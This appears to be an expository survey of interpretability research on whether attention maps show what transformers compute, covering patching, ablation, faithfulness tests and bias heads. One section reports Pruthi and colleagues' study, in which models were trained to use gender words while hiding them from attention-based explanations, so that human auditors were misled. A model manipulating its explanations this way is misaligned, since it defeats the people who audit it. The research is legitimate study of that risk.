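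A learned gate of 1 is ambiguous, because the head may be useful or may simply do no harm. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice, adding a slight pressure to open them the first time and to close them the second:

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) - \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first term rewards correct predictions. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the gates towards 1, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid, limited so that this pressure stays small. A head is *facilitating* if its gate stays open for both signs of $\lambda$, *interfering* if its gate stays closed for both, and *irrelevant* if its gate opens when $\lambda$ is positive and closes when it is negative.

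When the researchers removed heads in order of these scores, performance changed as the labels predicted. But refitting the gates often changed the labels. The table shows the percentage of facilitating heads in Llama 3.1 8B across ten runs with different random seeds.

| Task | In every run | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

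Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains many overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, so a head may be essential in one set and unnecessary in another. Some of the variation between runs could also come from the fitting. Either way, one run is not enough to show that a head is responsible for syntax.

They also fitted gates to separate two ways of giving a model a task. The gates had to stop the model from learning a task from ten examples in the prompt, without impairing its ability to follow a written instruction. After fitting the gates on five tasks, they tested them on a sixth. The model's accuracy from examples fell to zero, while its accuracy from instructions often stayed close to normal. With singular and plural nouns, however, accuracy from instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%, so the two abilities seem to share important heads on that task.

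### Patching weights instead of activations

A head can be important in activation patching because it passes on something that an earlier component produced. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, try to find the earlier component by copying weights between two versions of a model. One is a base model and the other has had further training to follow instructions. They copy one component's weights from the trained version to the base version, keep the prompt the same, and measure how much of the difference disappears:

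$$E_w(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with trained } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

Here $F$ measures how closely an internal vector matches a direction associated with following the instruction. A score of 0.3 means the new weights of component $c$ alone recover 30% of the difference. In the experiments, $c$ is an attention head or a single MLP neuron.

Sun and colleagues used activation patching and weight patching to study how Llama 3.2 3B follows an instruction to write in capital letters. Activation patching mostly identified heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in early layers. Removing the middle heads badly damaged the trained model's performance, but restoring them in the base model helped only a little. Restoring the early neurons helped much more. The researchers infer that the early neurons create the signal and the middle heads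 collect it and pass it on. When they traced what the most important heads depended on, they found many of the same neurons, which supports this account.

For heads, they copied only the query and output matrices, because several heads can share the same keys and values. The method would therefore miss any change training made to what a head reads through its value matrix, which may partly explain the contrast between heads and neurons. The scores also depend on the chosen direction, and the researchers found a reliable direction for only six types of instruction. For others, the directions were too weak to use.

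Exact weight patching is also slow. Testing every neuron in a 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days of computing time, while a gradient-based estimate took 28 seconds. But only 49% of the estimate's top 1,000 neurons were also in exact patching's top 1,000, and about two-thirds of the top 20 heads matched. Sun and colleagues therefore use the estimate to select candidates and exact patching to check them.

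## Experiments that compare attention with measured importance

Interventions give researchers a way to check attention maps. They can rank words, positions or heads by attention, rank them again by how much the output changes when they are altered, and compare the two rankings. The results look contradictory partly because researchers have tested three different claims:

- **Input importance:** the words with the largest attention weights affect the output most.
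- **Position importance:** the vectors at the positions with the largest weights affect the output most. These vectors can hold information from other words, so this claim can be true when the claim about words is false.
- **Head importance:** heads with a sharp or recognisable attention pattern affect the output more than other heads.

### The 2019 dispute

The best-known comparisons date from 2019 and mostly use recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. The usual type, a bidirectional LSTM, reads in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors with weights $\alpha_t$, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. With two classes, this is

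$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

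They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to measure how well attention agrees with gradients, which show how much the prediction responds to a small change in each input word. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.4 means that attention and gradients rank 70% of word pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0 means they do so for 50%. The table gives the average τ for the recurrent network and for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, with ranges covering the two predicted classes.

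| Task | Recurrent network | Words processed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |

The gap between the columns suggests that mixing is the main problem. In a recurrent network, the vector at "waste" also reflects the words around it, so the attention weight on that vector is a poor measure of what the word itself contributed. Rank correlations can also be low because a text has many unimportant words whose order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace accept this, but noise should have lowered the simpler model's figures too, and it lowered them much less.

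"Attention is not Explanation" also tested whether changing the attention weights changes the prediction, first by shuffling each text's weights 100 times, and then by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Such alternatives were common. The clearest exception was among patients whom the model classed as diabetic, where shuffling often changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words in a record are nearly conclusive.

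The formula for $\hat{y}$ shows how the weights can matter so little. Suppose a text has three positions where $\theta \cdot h_t$ is −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Any weights will then give a prediction between 0.009 and 0.011. The word "waste" may still have decided the outcome, because the recurrent network could have used it to make all three numbers negative. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the prediction did not depend on where the attention went, but it does not show that the highlighted word was unimportant. (Long inputs make alternatives easier to find even without such similar vectors, as the non-identifiability result for transformers shows.)

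Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the importance of individual positions. They set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran only the part of the classifier after the attention layer. This is an easier test for attention than explaining the role of the original words, because it leaves out everything before the attention layer.

Removing the position with the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random position. When it did not, the two positions mostly had similar weights. But many of the changes were tiny. In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts, even though most texts had only a few sentences.

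Serrano and Smith then removed positions one after another until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks positions well, removing them from highest to lowest attention weight should change the class after few removals. Ranking positions by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often required fewer. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before the attention layer), it did so for more than half of the texts.

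The type of encoder made a large difference. Changing the class often took a large share of the positions with recurrent encoders, and fewer with convolutional encoders, which mix only neighbouring words. With no encoder, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for their simpler model, although the two papers measure different things.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to their alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding an alternative does not make the original wrong.

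Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One replaces the learned weights with equal weights, since attention can explain little in a model that does not need it. On the two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by less than 0.01, so they dropped both tasks. Another test retrains the model from different random starting points to measure how much the weights normally vary. They varied little for sentiment but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients less surprising.

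The third test gives the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this model too. The fourth trains a complete adversarial model, with loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term keeps the adversary's predictions $\hat{y}_a$ close to the original model's predictions $\hat{y}_b$. The second term rewards attention that differs from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. The table shows F1 scores.

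| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Isolated words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Isolated words, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Isolated words, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
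| Isolated words, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights helped the simpler model more than the weights that model learned itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversarial model's weights were much less useful to it, except on the anaemia task. Still, on all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial model that matched the original F1 score while its attention differed substantially, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51 out of a maximum of 0.69. The alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for individual texts differed even more.

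These tests only indirectly address whether a model's attention weights show which words it used. The results for isolated words show that the LSTM's weights mark words that are useful for the task, but the LSTM may have used others. The adversary is a separate model with its own parameters, so its attention could accurately describe its own calculation.

Jain and Wallace's main conclusions and all of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests concern recurrent classifiers with one attention layer. Serrano and Smith varied the encoder, and some of their models had two attention layers, but they tested only the last layer. In all these classifiers, everything the model uses to choose a class passes through one weighted average. This is not true of a transformer, so the 2019 figures are weak evidence of how well attention in BERT or GPT-2 would do on the same tests. The mixing explanation transfers better,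 because vectors in a transformer's later layers are also mixtures.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, or a faithful one, which reflects what the model computes. An attention map that highlights "waste" in a negative review is plausible whether or not the classifier used the word. A plausible map may be enough for someone looking for the relevant sentence in a long document, but an auditor checking whether a hiring model uses gender needs a faithful explanation.

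Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how far the two can come apart. They trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention, by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in I} \alpha_t\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of words to hide. The penalty is $0.01\lambda$ if these words receive 1% of the attention, $0.69\lambda$ if they receive 50%, and $4.6\lambda$ if they receive 99%.

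One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. A recurrent classifier was right 96.4% of the time with gender words and 93.3% without them. Under normal training, it gave 50.3% of its attention to gender words. When training penalised attention to those words, the share fell to 0.08% but accuracy stayed at 96.4%, so the model was almost certainly still using gender.

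Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty on attention to pronouns, using a task where the label depended only on the pronouns. BERT reached 99.9% accuracy, compared with 72.8% when the pronouns were removed, although the pronouns received less than 0.001% of the attention they measured. On a sentiment task, however, the same kind of penalty lowered a recurrent classifier's accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT's hardly changed.

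The models used different workarounds. The recurrent network copied information about gender to neighbouring words before the attention layer. In the pronoun task, this network still got more than 99% of the answers right when the researchers set the attention on pronouns to zero. A model without an encoder could not copy information between words in this way, so it made the pronouns' vectors longer, which offset their small weights. Its accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers set the attention on pronouns to zero.

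Pruthi and colleagues then showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of the predictions when the highlights showed ordinary attention, and for none when they showed the manipulated attention. They also rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). Highlights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method scored only 1.00, mostly because they fell on a single uninformative word. Three participants is a very small sample, although they agreed almost perfectly.

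Low attention to gender words is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores gender, especially if the developer had a reason to make it look that way. Changing "Ms." to "Mr." in the input and checking the prediction would be a more direct test. None of this means that ordinary training produces deceptive attention.

Plausibility can also fail to track faithfulness when nobody is trying to mislead. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested explanations of seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept only the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and measured how much of the prediction survived:

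$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, a model gives a film review a score of 0.78 for being positive. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, and 0.50 with an empty input, so the two words preserve 79% of the signal (0.22 of 0.28). Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test with 50 random sets of tokens for each text and reported how often the explanation did better than a random set.

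When the researchers deleted the other tokens from short film reviews, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in all seven models. Gradients therefore seem a doubtful standard for judging attention, and Jain and Wallace had themselves warned against treating gradients as ground truth. But attention's win rates were only 45% to 68%, and chance is 50%.

The way tokens were removed could also reverse the result. For Llama 3.2, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention won 86.4% of comparisons when the other tokens were deleted, but only 42.6% when they were replaced with text from other examples. Gradients stayed at about 83%. For a Qwen model on the same task, attention won about 77% with either method. This is much stronger evidence that the Qwen model's attention identified useful words.

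For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty compared the win rates with how well the highlighted tokens matched the tokens that people had marked as relevant. The correlation was close to zero for all three (below 0.04 in absolute value), so agreement with human judgement barely predicts whether an explanation passes this test.

### Does the highlighted word support the prediction?

A word can be important because it counts against the prediction. If a restaurant reviewer praises the "good service" but calls the food "horrible garbage", a classifier that predicts a negative rating may give "good" a large attention weight. Attention weights are never negative, so a map highlights both phrases in the same way, whether they support the prediction or count against it.

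Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They took the input with the largest score, removed it and recorded the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If an input's score was positive but the model's confidence rose without that input, the score had the wrong sign. Liu and colleagues call this a violation. The table shows the share of violations on restaurant and business reviews, news articles and questions about images.

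| Score | Reviews | News | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

In up to 40% of cases, the input with the most attention made the model less confident in its answer. Multiplying attention by the gradient nearly eliminates the problem. Liu and colleagues emphasise the gradient's sign, which shows whether more attention to an input would help the prediction. But using only the gradient's size also helps, and on news articles it helps more. Scores based on size alone are all positive, so the improvement must come from choosing different words. Attention here often seems to select a word with little or no useful effect, and it cannot show the direction of the effect.

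The test is relevant only if the reader takes a large attention weight as support for the answer. A reader who takes it as a sign of influence in either direction would not be wrong about "good". Liu and colleagues also did not include choosing a word at random among the methods they compared, so it is hard to say how much better than chance a violation rate of 0.31 is.

### Positions in transformers

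Researchers can patch each position in a transformer and compare the effect with the attention that position receives. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, did this in a small two-layer model that classifies elliptic curves (equations such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$) as rank 0 or rank 1. Rank 0 curves have finitely many rational solutions, and rank 1 curves have infinitely many.

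The model's input is a list of 128 numbers, $a_1$ to $a_{128}$. For most primes $p$, the number $a_p$ depends on how many solutions the equation has modulo $p$. The numbers at composite positions follow from those at primes; for example, $a_{26} = a_2 a_{13}$. The model predicts the rank with about 99% accuracy from this list.

Konda trained 50 such models, with 200 first-layer heads in total, and 198 of those heads gave more attention to prime positions than to composite ones. This preference makes mathematical sense. Patching confirmed that primes matter in the model that Konda examined most closely, but it did not confirm which primes matter. For each position, the table shows the attention it receives from one first-layer head and the share of the difference between a rank-0 and a rank-1 curve that is recovered by patching it.

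| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Prime 31 has the largest effect when patched but receives almost no attention. Prime 11 receives the most attention but is not among the ten positions with the largest patching effects. Prime 13 is high on both measures. Three composite positions (9, 25 and 26) are also in the top ten by patching, although they receive negligible attention.

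The mismatch is clear, but the two columns measure different things. The attention weights come from a single head, whereas patching replaces the whole vector at a position, which any head in the layer can read. Patching might also understate the role of prime 11 because of redundancy. The list contains ten other multiples of 11, such as 22 and 33, whose numbers depend on $a_{11}$, and patching position 11 leaves these unchanged. Prime 31 has only three other multiples in the list. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, since 13 also has many multiples and still ranks second. All the effects are also small, so the order of positions with similar effects may not mean much.

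A similar mismatch appears when attention runs over layers instead of positions. In Block Attention Residuals, a new architecture, each part of a layer uses softmax weights to set how much it reads from the input embedding, completed groups of earlier layers and the current state. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) removed one source at a time and rescaled the remaining weights, much as Serrano and Smith had done with words.

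For the MLPs, the current state had an average weight of 0.60 and the embedding 0.23. Removing the current state lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.25, but removing the embedding lowered it by 6.38. The most recently completed group of layers had a weight of about 0.09, and removing it had no detectable effect. Javadov studied one trained model on 200 artificial lookup questions with four options each, and the model answered only 54% correctly. The results are a good reason to test such weights, but they do not show how often such weights are misleading in stronger models.

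### Attention between genes

Biologists use attention maps to learn about cells. scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells, with genes as tokens. If gene A attends strongly to gene B, some researchers take this as a sign that one regulates the other.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared such links with the results of experiments that suppress one gene and record which others change. The comparison used AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed has a higher score than one that did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. The main tests used Geneformer and 280 suppressed genes in the human cell line K562.

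Attention in a layer chosen in advance scored 0.704, almost the same as the 0.703 from simple correlations between the activity of two genes. The variance of a gene's activity between cells scored 0.881 without any information about which gene had been suppressed, probably because genes that vary a lot are more likely to change whichever gene is suppressed. A model that combined this variance with average activity and how often a gene goes undetected scored 0.895. Adding attention to this model lowered its score by 0.0004.

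In retinal cells, attention scored 0.747 and correlation scored 0.658. But the properties of individual genes scored 0.942, and adding attention raised that score by only 0.0001. A researcher who compared attention only with correlation would have concluded that the model had learned something new about gene regulation.

In these models, attention in earlier layers matched known interactions between proteins, and attention in later layers matched known regulatory links. But attention added nothing to the prediction of what happens when a gene is suppressed. This result concerns how well attention describes real cells, so it does not show that attention is unimportant to Geneformer's own predictions.

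Kendiukhov also tested the importance of attention heads by removing those that best matched known regulatory links. Removing the top 50 of 324 heads lowered the AUROC only from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads make no causal contribution to predicting the effects of suppressing a gene.

This conclusion seems too strong. The AUROC appears to come from the attention weights in layer 13, not from the model's output. Removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left it at exactly 0.704, as one would expect if the score depends on weights the model has already calculated by then. When Kendiukhov measured the output itself, removing the regulatory heads changed the logits 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. These heads therefore seem to matter a great deal to Geneformer,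 even if their attention doesn't help predict the experimental results.

### Heads with similar patterns and different effects

Researchers often pick out a head because its attention pattern is sharp. Voita and colleagues found that confident heads in translation models were mostly also the relevant ones, with one important exception. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more even contrast in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Three heads in each layer attend between groups of columns.

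One experiment used normalised entropy to measure how concentrated each head's attention was. This entropy is 0 when one position gets all the weight and 1 when all positions get the same weight. On a task where the model had to learn the formula $y = ab + c$, heads 0 and 2 in the first layer both had an entropy of 0.22. Removing head 2 changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the next largest effect of any head in the model. Removing head 0 had almost no effect. Entropy does not depend on which columns a head attends to or what it reads from them, so it could not have distinguished the two heads.

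Attention and interventions agreed better elsewhere in the model. Head 2's attention was most concentrated in layer 6, where patching it also had the largest effect on the same task. But patching head 0 in layer 13 had an equally large effect, although that head spreads its attention broadly in most layers. Low attention entropy therefore helped locate the layer where patching head 2 had the most effect, but it was a poor way to compare heads. The study covers two artificial datasets, and the layer where removing head 2 mattered most was the first in one and the seventeenth in the other.

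### When blocking confirms what a head reads

The most detailed agreement between attention and measured importance comes from *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026), which examined how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, with all 5,651 possible codes listed in the prompt. The model reasons in text and writes each code one character at a time. In "N18.9", the letter N stands for a broad area of medicine, so the researcher can study the model's choice of that area at a single token.

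Saha Roy first measured how much heads affected the model's preference for the token it wrote, without using attention maps to choose the heads. Removing 8 of the 1,600 heads eliminated 62% of the preference for the first letter. Copying the outputs of the same 8 heads into a run on another patient's summary restored 67% of the original decision. Random sets of 8 heads had almost no effect in either test.

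Saha Roy used attention only after identifying the important heads, to see what they attended to. Some, such as L28H21 (head 21 in layer 28), attended to the part of the code list that began with the chosen letter. Another head, L30H11, mattered when the model had to choose between two similar codes. It gave 33% of its attention to earlier mentions of the code that the model did not choose, compared with 2% for random heads.

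To test these descriptions, Saha Roy blocked each head's attention to the text it seemed to draw information from. This removed all of L30H11's effect on the decision and 70% of L28H21's. Blocking a matched set of other positions removed none of either head's effect. For these heads, the attention map correctly identified where the information came from. This test gives stronger evidence than showing that a head matters and has a recognisable pattern, because those two facts could be unrelated.

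The test does not establish what L30H11 does with the earlier code. The preference for the chosen code fell when Saha Roy edited the earlier code out of the model's reasoning, but whether a filler or another code replaced it made no detectable difference. The head might be comparing the two codes, or the edit might have disrupted the text. The model was also not very accurate at coding (its F1 score was 0.168), so the results for these heads explain its choices but not how to make a correct diagnosis.

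Saha Roy looked at the attention maps of heads that interventions had already identified, so the agreement shows that attention can reveal what an important head reads, but not that a reader could have found those heads by looking through 1,600 maps.

An attention map taken at the moment of the decision can also miss earlier steps. When the model wrote the first letter, some important heads put 73% to 84% of their attention on the model's own reasoning, which could be misread as the model ignoring the patient's record. In 36% of these decisions, the model could already give the right letter when forced to answer early, typically about 7 tokens before writing it. The heads that were important at that earlier point were mostly different, and they put 25% of their attention on the discharge summary, compared with 8% for random heads.

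Saha Roy then trained smaller models to attend where Qwen3-14B's important heads attend. In a model trained this way, the heads that carried the first-letter decision attended more to the evidence marked by human coders than the corresponding heads in a model trained only on the written reasoning. This was true for 220 of 228 Spanish case reports, and it makes the attention more plausible. However, a preregistered test detected no increase in how much the models' decisions depended on the evidence.

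## Coreference heads, from attention map to causal test

The study of diagnosis codes found important heads by intervention and then looked at their attention. Research on coreference mostly started with attention maps, because a line from a pronoun to the person it refers to is easy to recognise there. Researchers have since tested several of the heads found this way, often revising their account of what the heads do.

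### A BERT head that finds antecedents

Clark and colleagues looked for a coreference head in BERT with the method they had used for grammar. Annotators had marked the mentions (expressions that refer to a person or thing) in the texts and linked those that refer to the same thing. For each mention with an antecedent, the researchers checked whether its main word attended most to the main word of one of its antecedents. In head 5-4 (layer 5, head 4), it did so 65% of the time.

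"What Does BERT Look At?" compares the head with three simple methods. The first picks the nearest other mention, and the second picks the nearest mention with the same main word. The third applies rules in order, looking for a mention with identical text, then one with the same main word, then one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally accepting any other mention.

For comparison, Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020), in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, ran the same test on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with random, untrained weights. The table shows the percentage of mentions for which each method found a correct antecedent.

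| Method | All | Pronouns | Names | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Best head of an untrained RoBERTa | 50 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Head 5-4 of BERT | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |
| Rules | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |

Head 5-4 performs almost as well as the rules on a harder task. The rules choose only among the marked mentions, while the head can attend to any word in the text. The head also does well on common nouns, and Clark and colleagues suggest this may be because it can match synonyms.

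For pronouns, any antecedent counts as correct, so a "he" that attends to an earlier "he" scores as well as one that attends to "the doctor". The same-word method gets 47% of pronouns right by picking an earlier use of the same pronoun. The head's 64% therefore doesn't measure how often it links a pronoun to a name or a noun.

On pronouns and common nouns, the untrained model scores almost the same as the same-word method, which suggests that its best head mostly finds repeated words. Head 5-4 beats the untrained model by 13 to 17 points, depending on the type of mention, and this margin is better evidence that BERT has learned something than the 65% score. The two papers' results are only roughly comparable. Deshpande and Narasimhan's best BERT head scored 70%, and their rules scored 66%.

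### Does a language model need such a head?

The accuracy of head 5-4 does not show whether BERT uses the link. The direct test would be to remove the head and measure how well BERT predicts masked words that depend on an antecedent. Deshpande and Narasimhan did something less direct, which was to train models whose heads had little opportunity to track coreference. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

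$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} + \alpha_t \sum_h \lVert A^h - P^h \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$ is the loss for predicting masked words, $A^h$ is the attention map of a guided head, and $P^h$ is a fixed pattern. In each layer, one guided head had to attend to the next token, another to the previous token, and the other guided heads to the first token of the text. The weight $\alpha_t$ fell to zero during training, so by the end nothing forced the heads to keep these patterns.

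The table compares three 12-layer models. The last two columns show the accuracy of each model's best head on the annotated texts and on artificial sentences such as "The CEO led her company to success".

| Heads guided | Loss on new text (lower is better) | Annotated texts | Artificial sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.47 | 68% | 87% |
| Half | 2.29 | 28% | 84% |
| All | 2.31 | 21% | 0% |

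The models with guided heads predicted masked words better, although their best heads did worse on the annotated texts than those of an untrained model. Deshpande and Narasimhan conclude that a model can be good at language modelling without a single head that tracks coreference. This holds for the model with all heads guided, but the half-guided model is a weaker example because one of its heads still found the antecedent in 84% of the artificial sentences.

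The result is also only limited evidence against head 5-4. The loss is averaged over all masked words, most of which probably do not depend on coreference. Training was limited to four days and the guidance sped it up, so the lower loss may partly reflect how far each model had got in training. The accuracy score counts only the token with a head's largest attention weight, but a head can also move information from an antecedent with the second-largest weight. The experiment shows that a model can do without an obvious coreference head if it trains that way from the start, but BERT may still rely on the one it has.

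Tests on other BERT heads are a reason for caution. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on the model, notes that some heads seem to encode relations between participants in an event, but that disabling them might not hurt performance on downstream tasks. The survey also notes that such tests have a weakness, because they assume particular knowledge sits in particular heads.

### The doctor and the nurse

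Vig found a similar head in GPT-2 small in 2019, while looking for gender bias. Vig gave the model two prompts that differ only in the last word and let it continue with the most likely token at each step. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", it wrote "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about.'" When "He" replaced "She", it wrote "asked her if she ever had a heart attack."

The continuations suggest that the model took "she" to be the nurse and "he" to be the doctor. Vig then looked at a head whose attention pattern resembled coreference and found that it linked the same pairs. Vig concluded that the model's coreference mechanism "may encode gender bias", and suggested that someone could find the neurons responsible and change them.

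The attention and the text agree, but the example leaves four things unproved:

- **That the head affects the continuation.** Other heads may have identified the nurse already, and GPT-2 might write the same sentence without this one.
- **That the choice of person determines the continuation.** "Said" could simply be a likely word after "She", whoever she is.
- **That gender stereotypes explain the attention.** The doctor always asks and the nurse always answers, so the prompts do not separate a person's job from their role in the sentence. Swapping the two nouns would.
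- **That the pattern is general.** This is one sentence with two endings.

### Testing the attention weights themselves

A year later, Vig and colleagues tested this kind of attention with the mediation analysis they had applied to "The nurse said that". They used two datasets, Winobias and Winogender, whose sentences mention two people and then a pronoun. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. Their measure of bias is

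$$y = \frac{p(\text{was screaming})}{p(\text{was caring})}$$

Changing "she" to "he" should raise this ratio if the model associates nurses with women and farmers with men. To measure a head's indirect effect, the researchers kept "she" in the prompt but gave the head the attention weights it would have had with "he", without changing its value vectors. This addresses the first gap in the doctor-and-nurse example almost exactly, because it changes only where the head attends.

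In GPT-2 small, changing the pronoun raised the ratio by an average of 25% on Winobias and 10% on Winogender. In the largest GPT-2 model, the increases were 105% and 34%. These averages exclude sentences with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 Winobias sentences, which implies that about 44 had gone against the stereotype or shown no effect. Without the filter, the average was 11.5%. GPT-2 therefore often does not follow the stereotype, and the heads the researchers identified are the ones that matter when it does.

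The indirect effects were concentrated in the middle layers. When the researchers added heads one at a time, always choosing the one that increased the effect most, 10 of the 144 heads were enough to match the effect of changing all of them. The first six came from layers 4 and 5 (counting from zero). Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect.

The effect of changing all heads together was close to the sum of their separate effects, with differences of 0.7% to 11.3% across the GPT-2 models. The heads therefore worked mostly independently in this experiment, so testing them one at a time is more reliable than in the name-completion circuit, where backup heads took over.

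In every model except the smallest, more of the effect went through the attention weights than around them. The rest is the second gap in Vig's example, where the vector for "he" may make "was caring" less likely than the vector for "she" does, whichever person the pronoun refers to.

The maps of the three heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT-2 small were quite different:

| Head | Where it attends from the pronoun |
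|---|---|
| 5-10 | To the person who fits the stereotype |
| 5-8 | To the words just after that person |
| 4-6 | To the person who does not fit the stereotype |

Vig had picked out head 5-10 by eye in 2019. This is a success for the attention map, because a randomly chosen head would have had about a 2% chance of being in the top three.

Someone reading the attention maps would probably not have chosen the other two heads. Head 5-8 attends to the words after the noun rather than the noun itself. In a decoder, those positions can hold information that an earlier head copied from the noun, so attending to them may work just as well as attending to the noun.

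Head 4-6 is harder to explain. From "she", it attends to the farmer, which looks like evidence against a stereotyped reading. Yet giving it the attention pattern for "he", which focuses on the nurse, makes the continuation about the farmer more likely. This may be because the head lowers the score of whatever fits the person it attends to, much as head 10.7 suppresses copied words, but Vig and colleagues did not test this explanation.

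BERT fills in masked words rather than continuing a text, so there is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several tokens. In a large BERT model, the effects were concentrated in a few heads under one scoring method but not under another. Where a behaviour appears to be located can therefore depend partly on how researchers measure the output.

### Different sentences, different heads

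Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, also looked for gender bias in GPT-2 small, but used prompts like "The nurse said that", where the model has to produce the pronoun itself. They applied three causal methods, and five heads ranked in the top ten under all three. Most of the heads were in the final layers rather than the middle layers.

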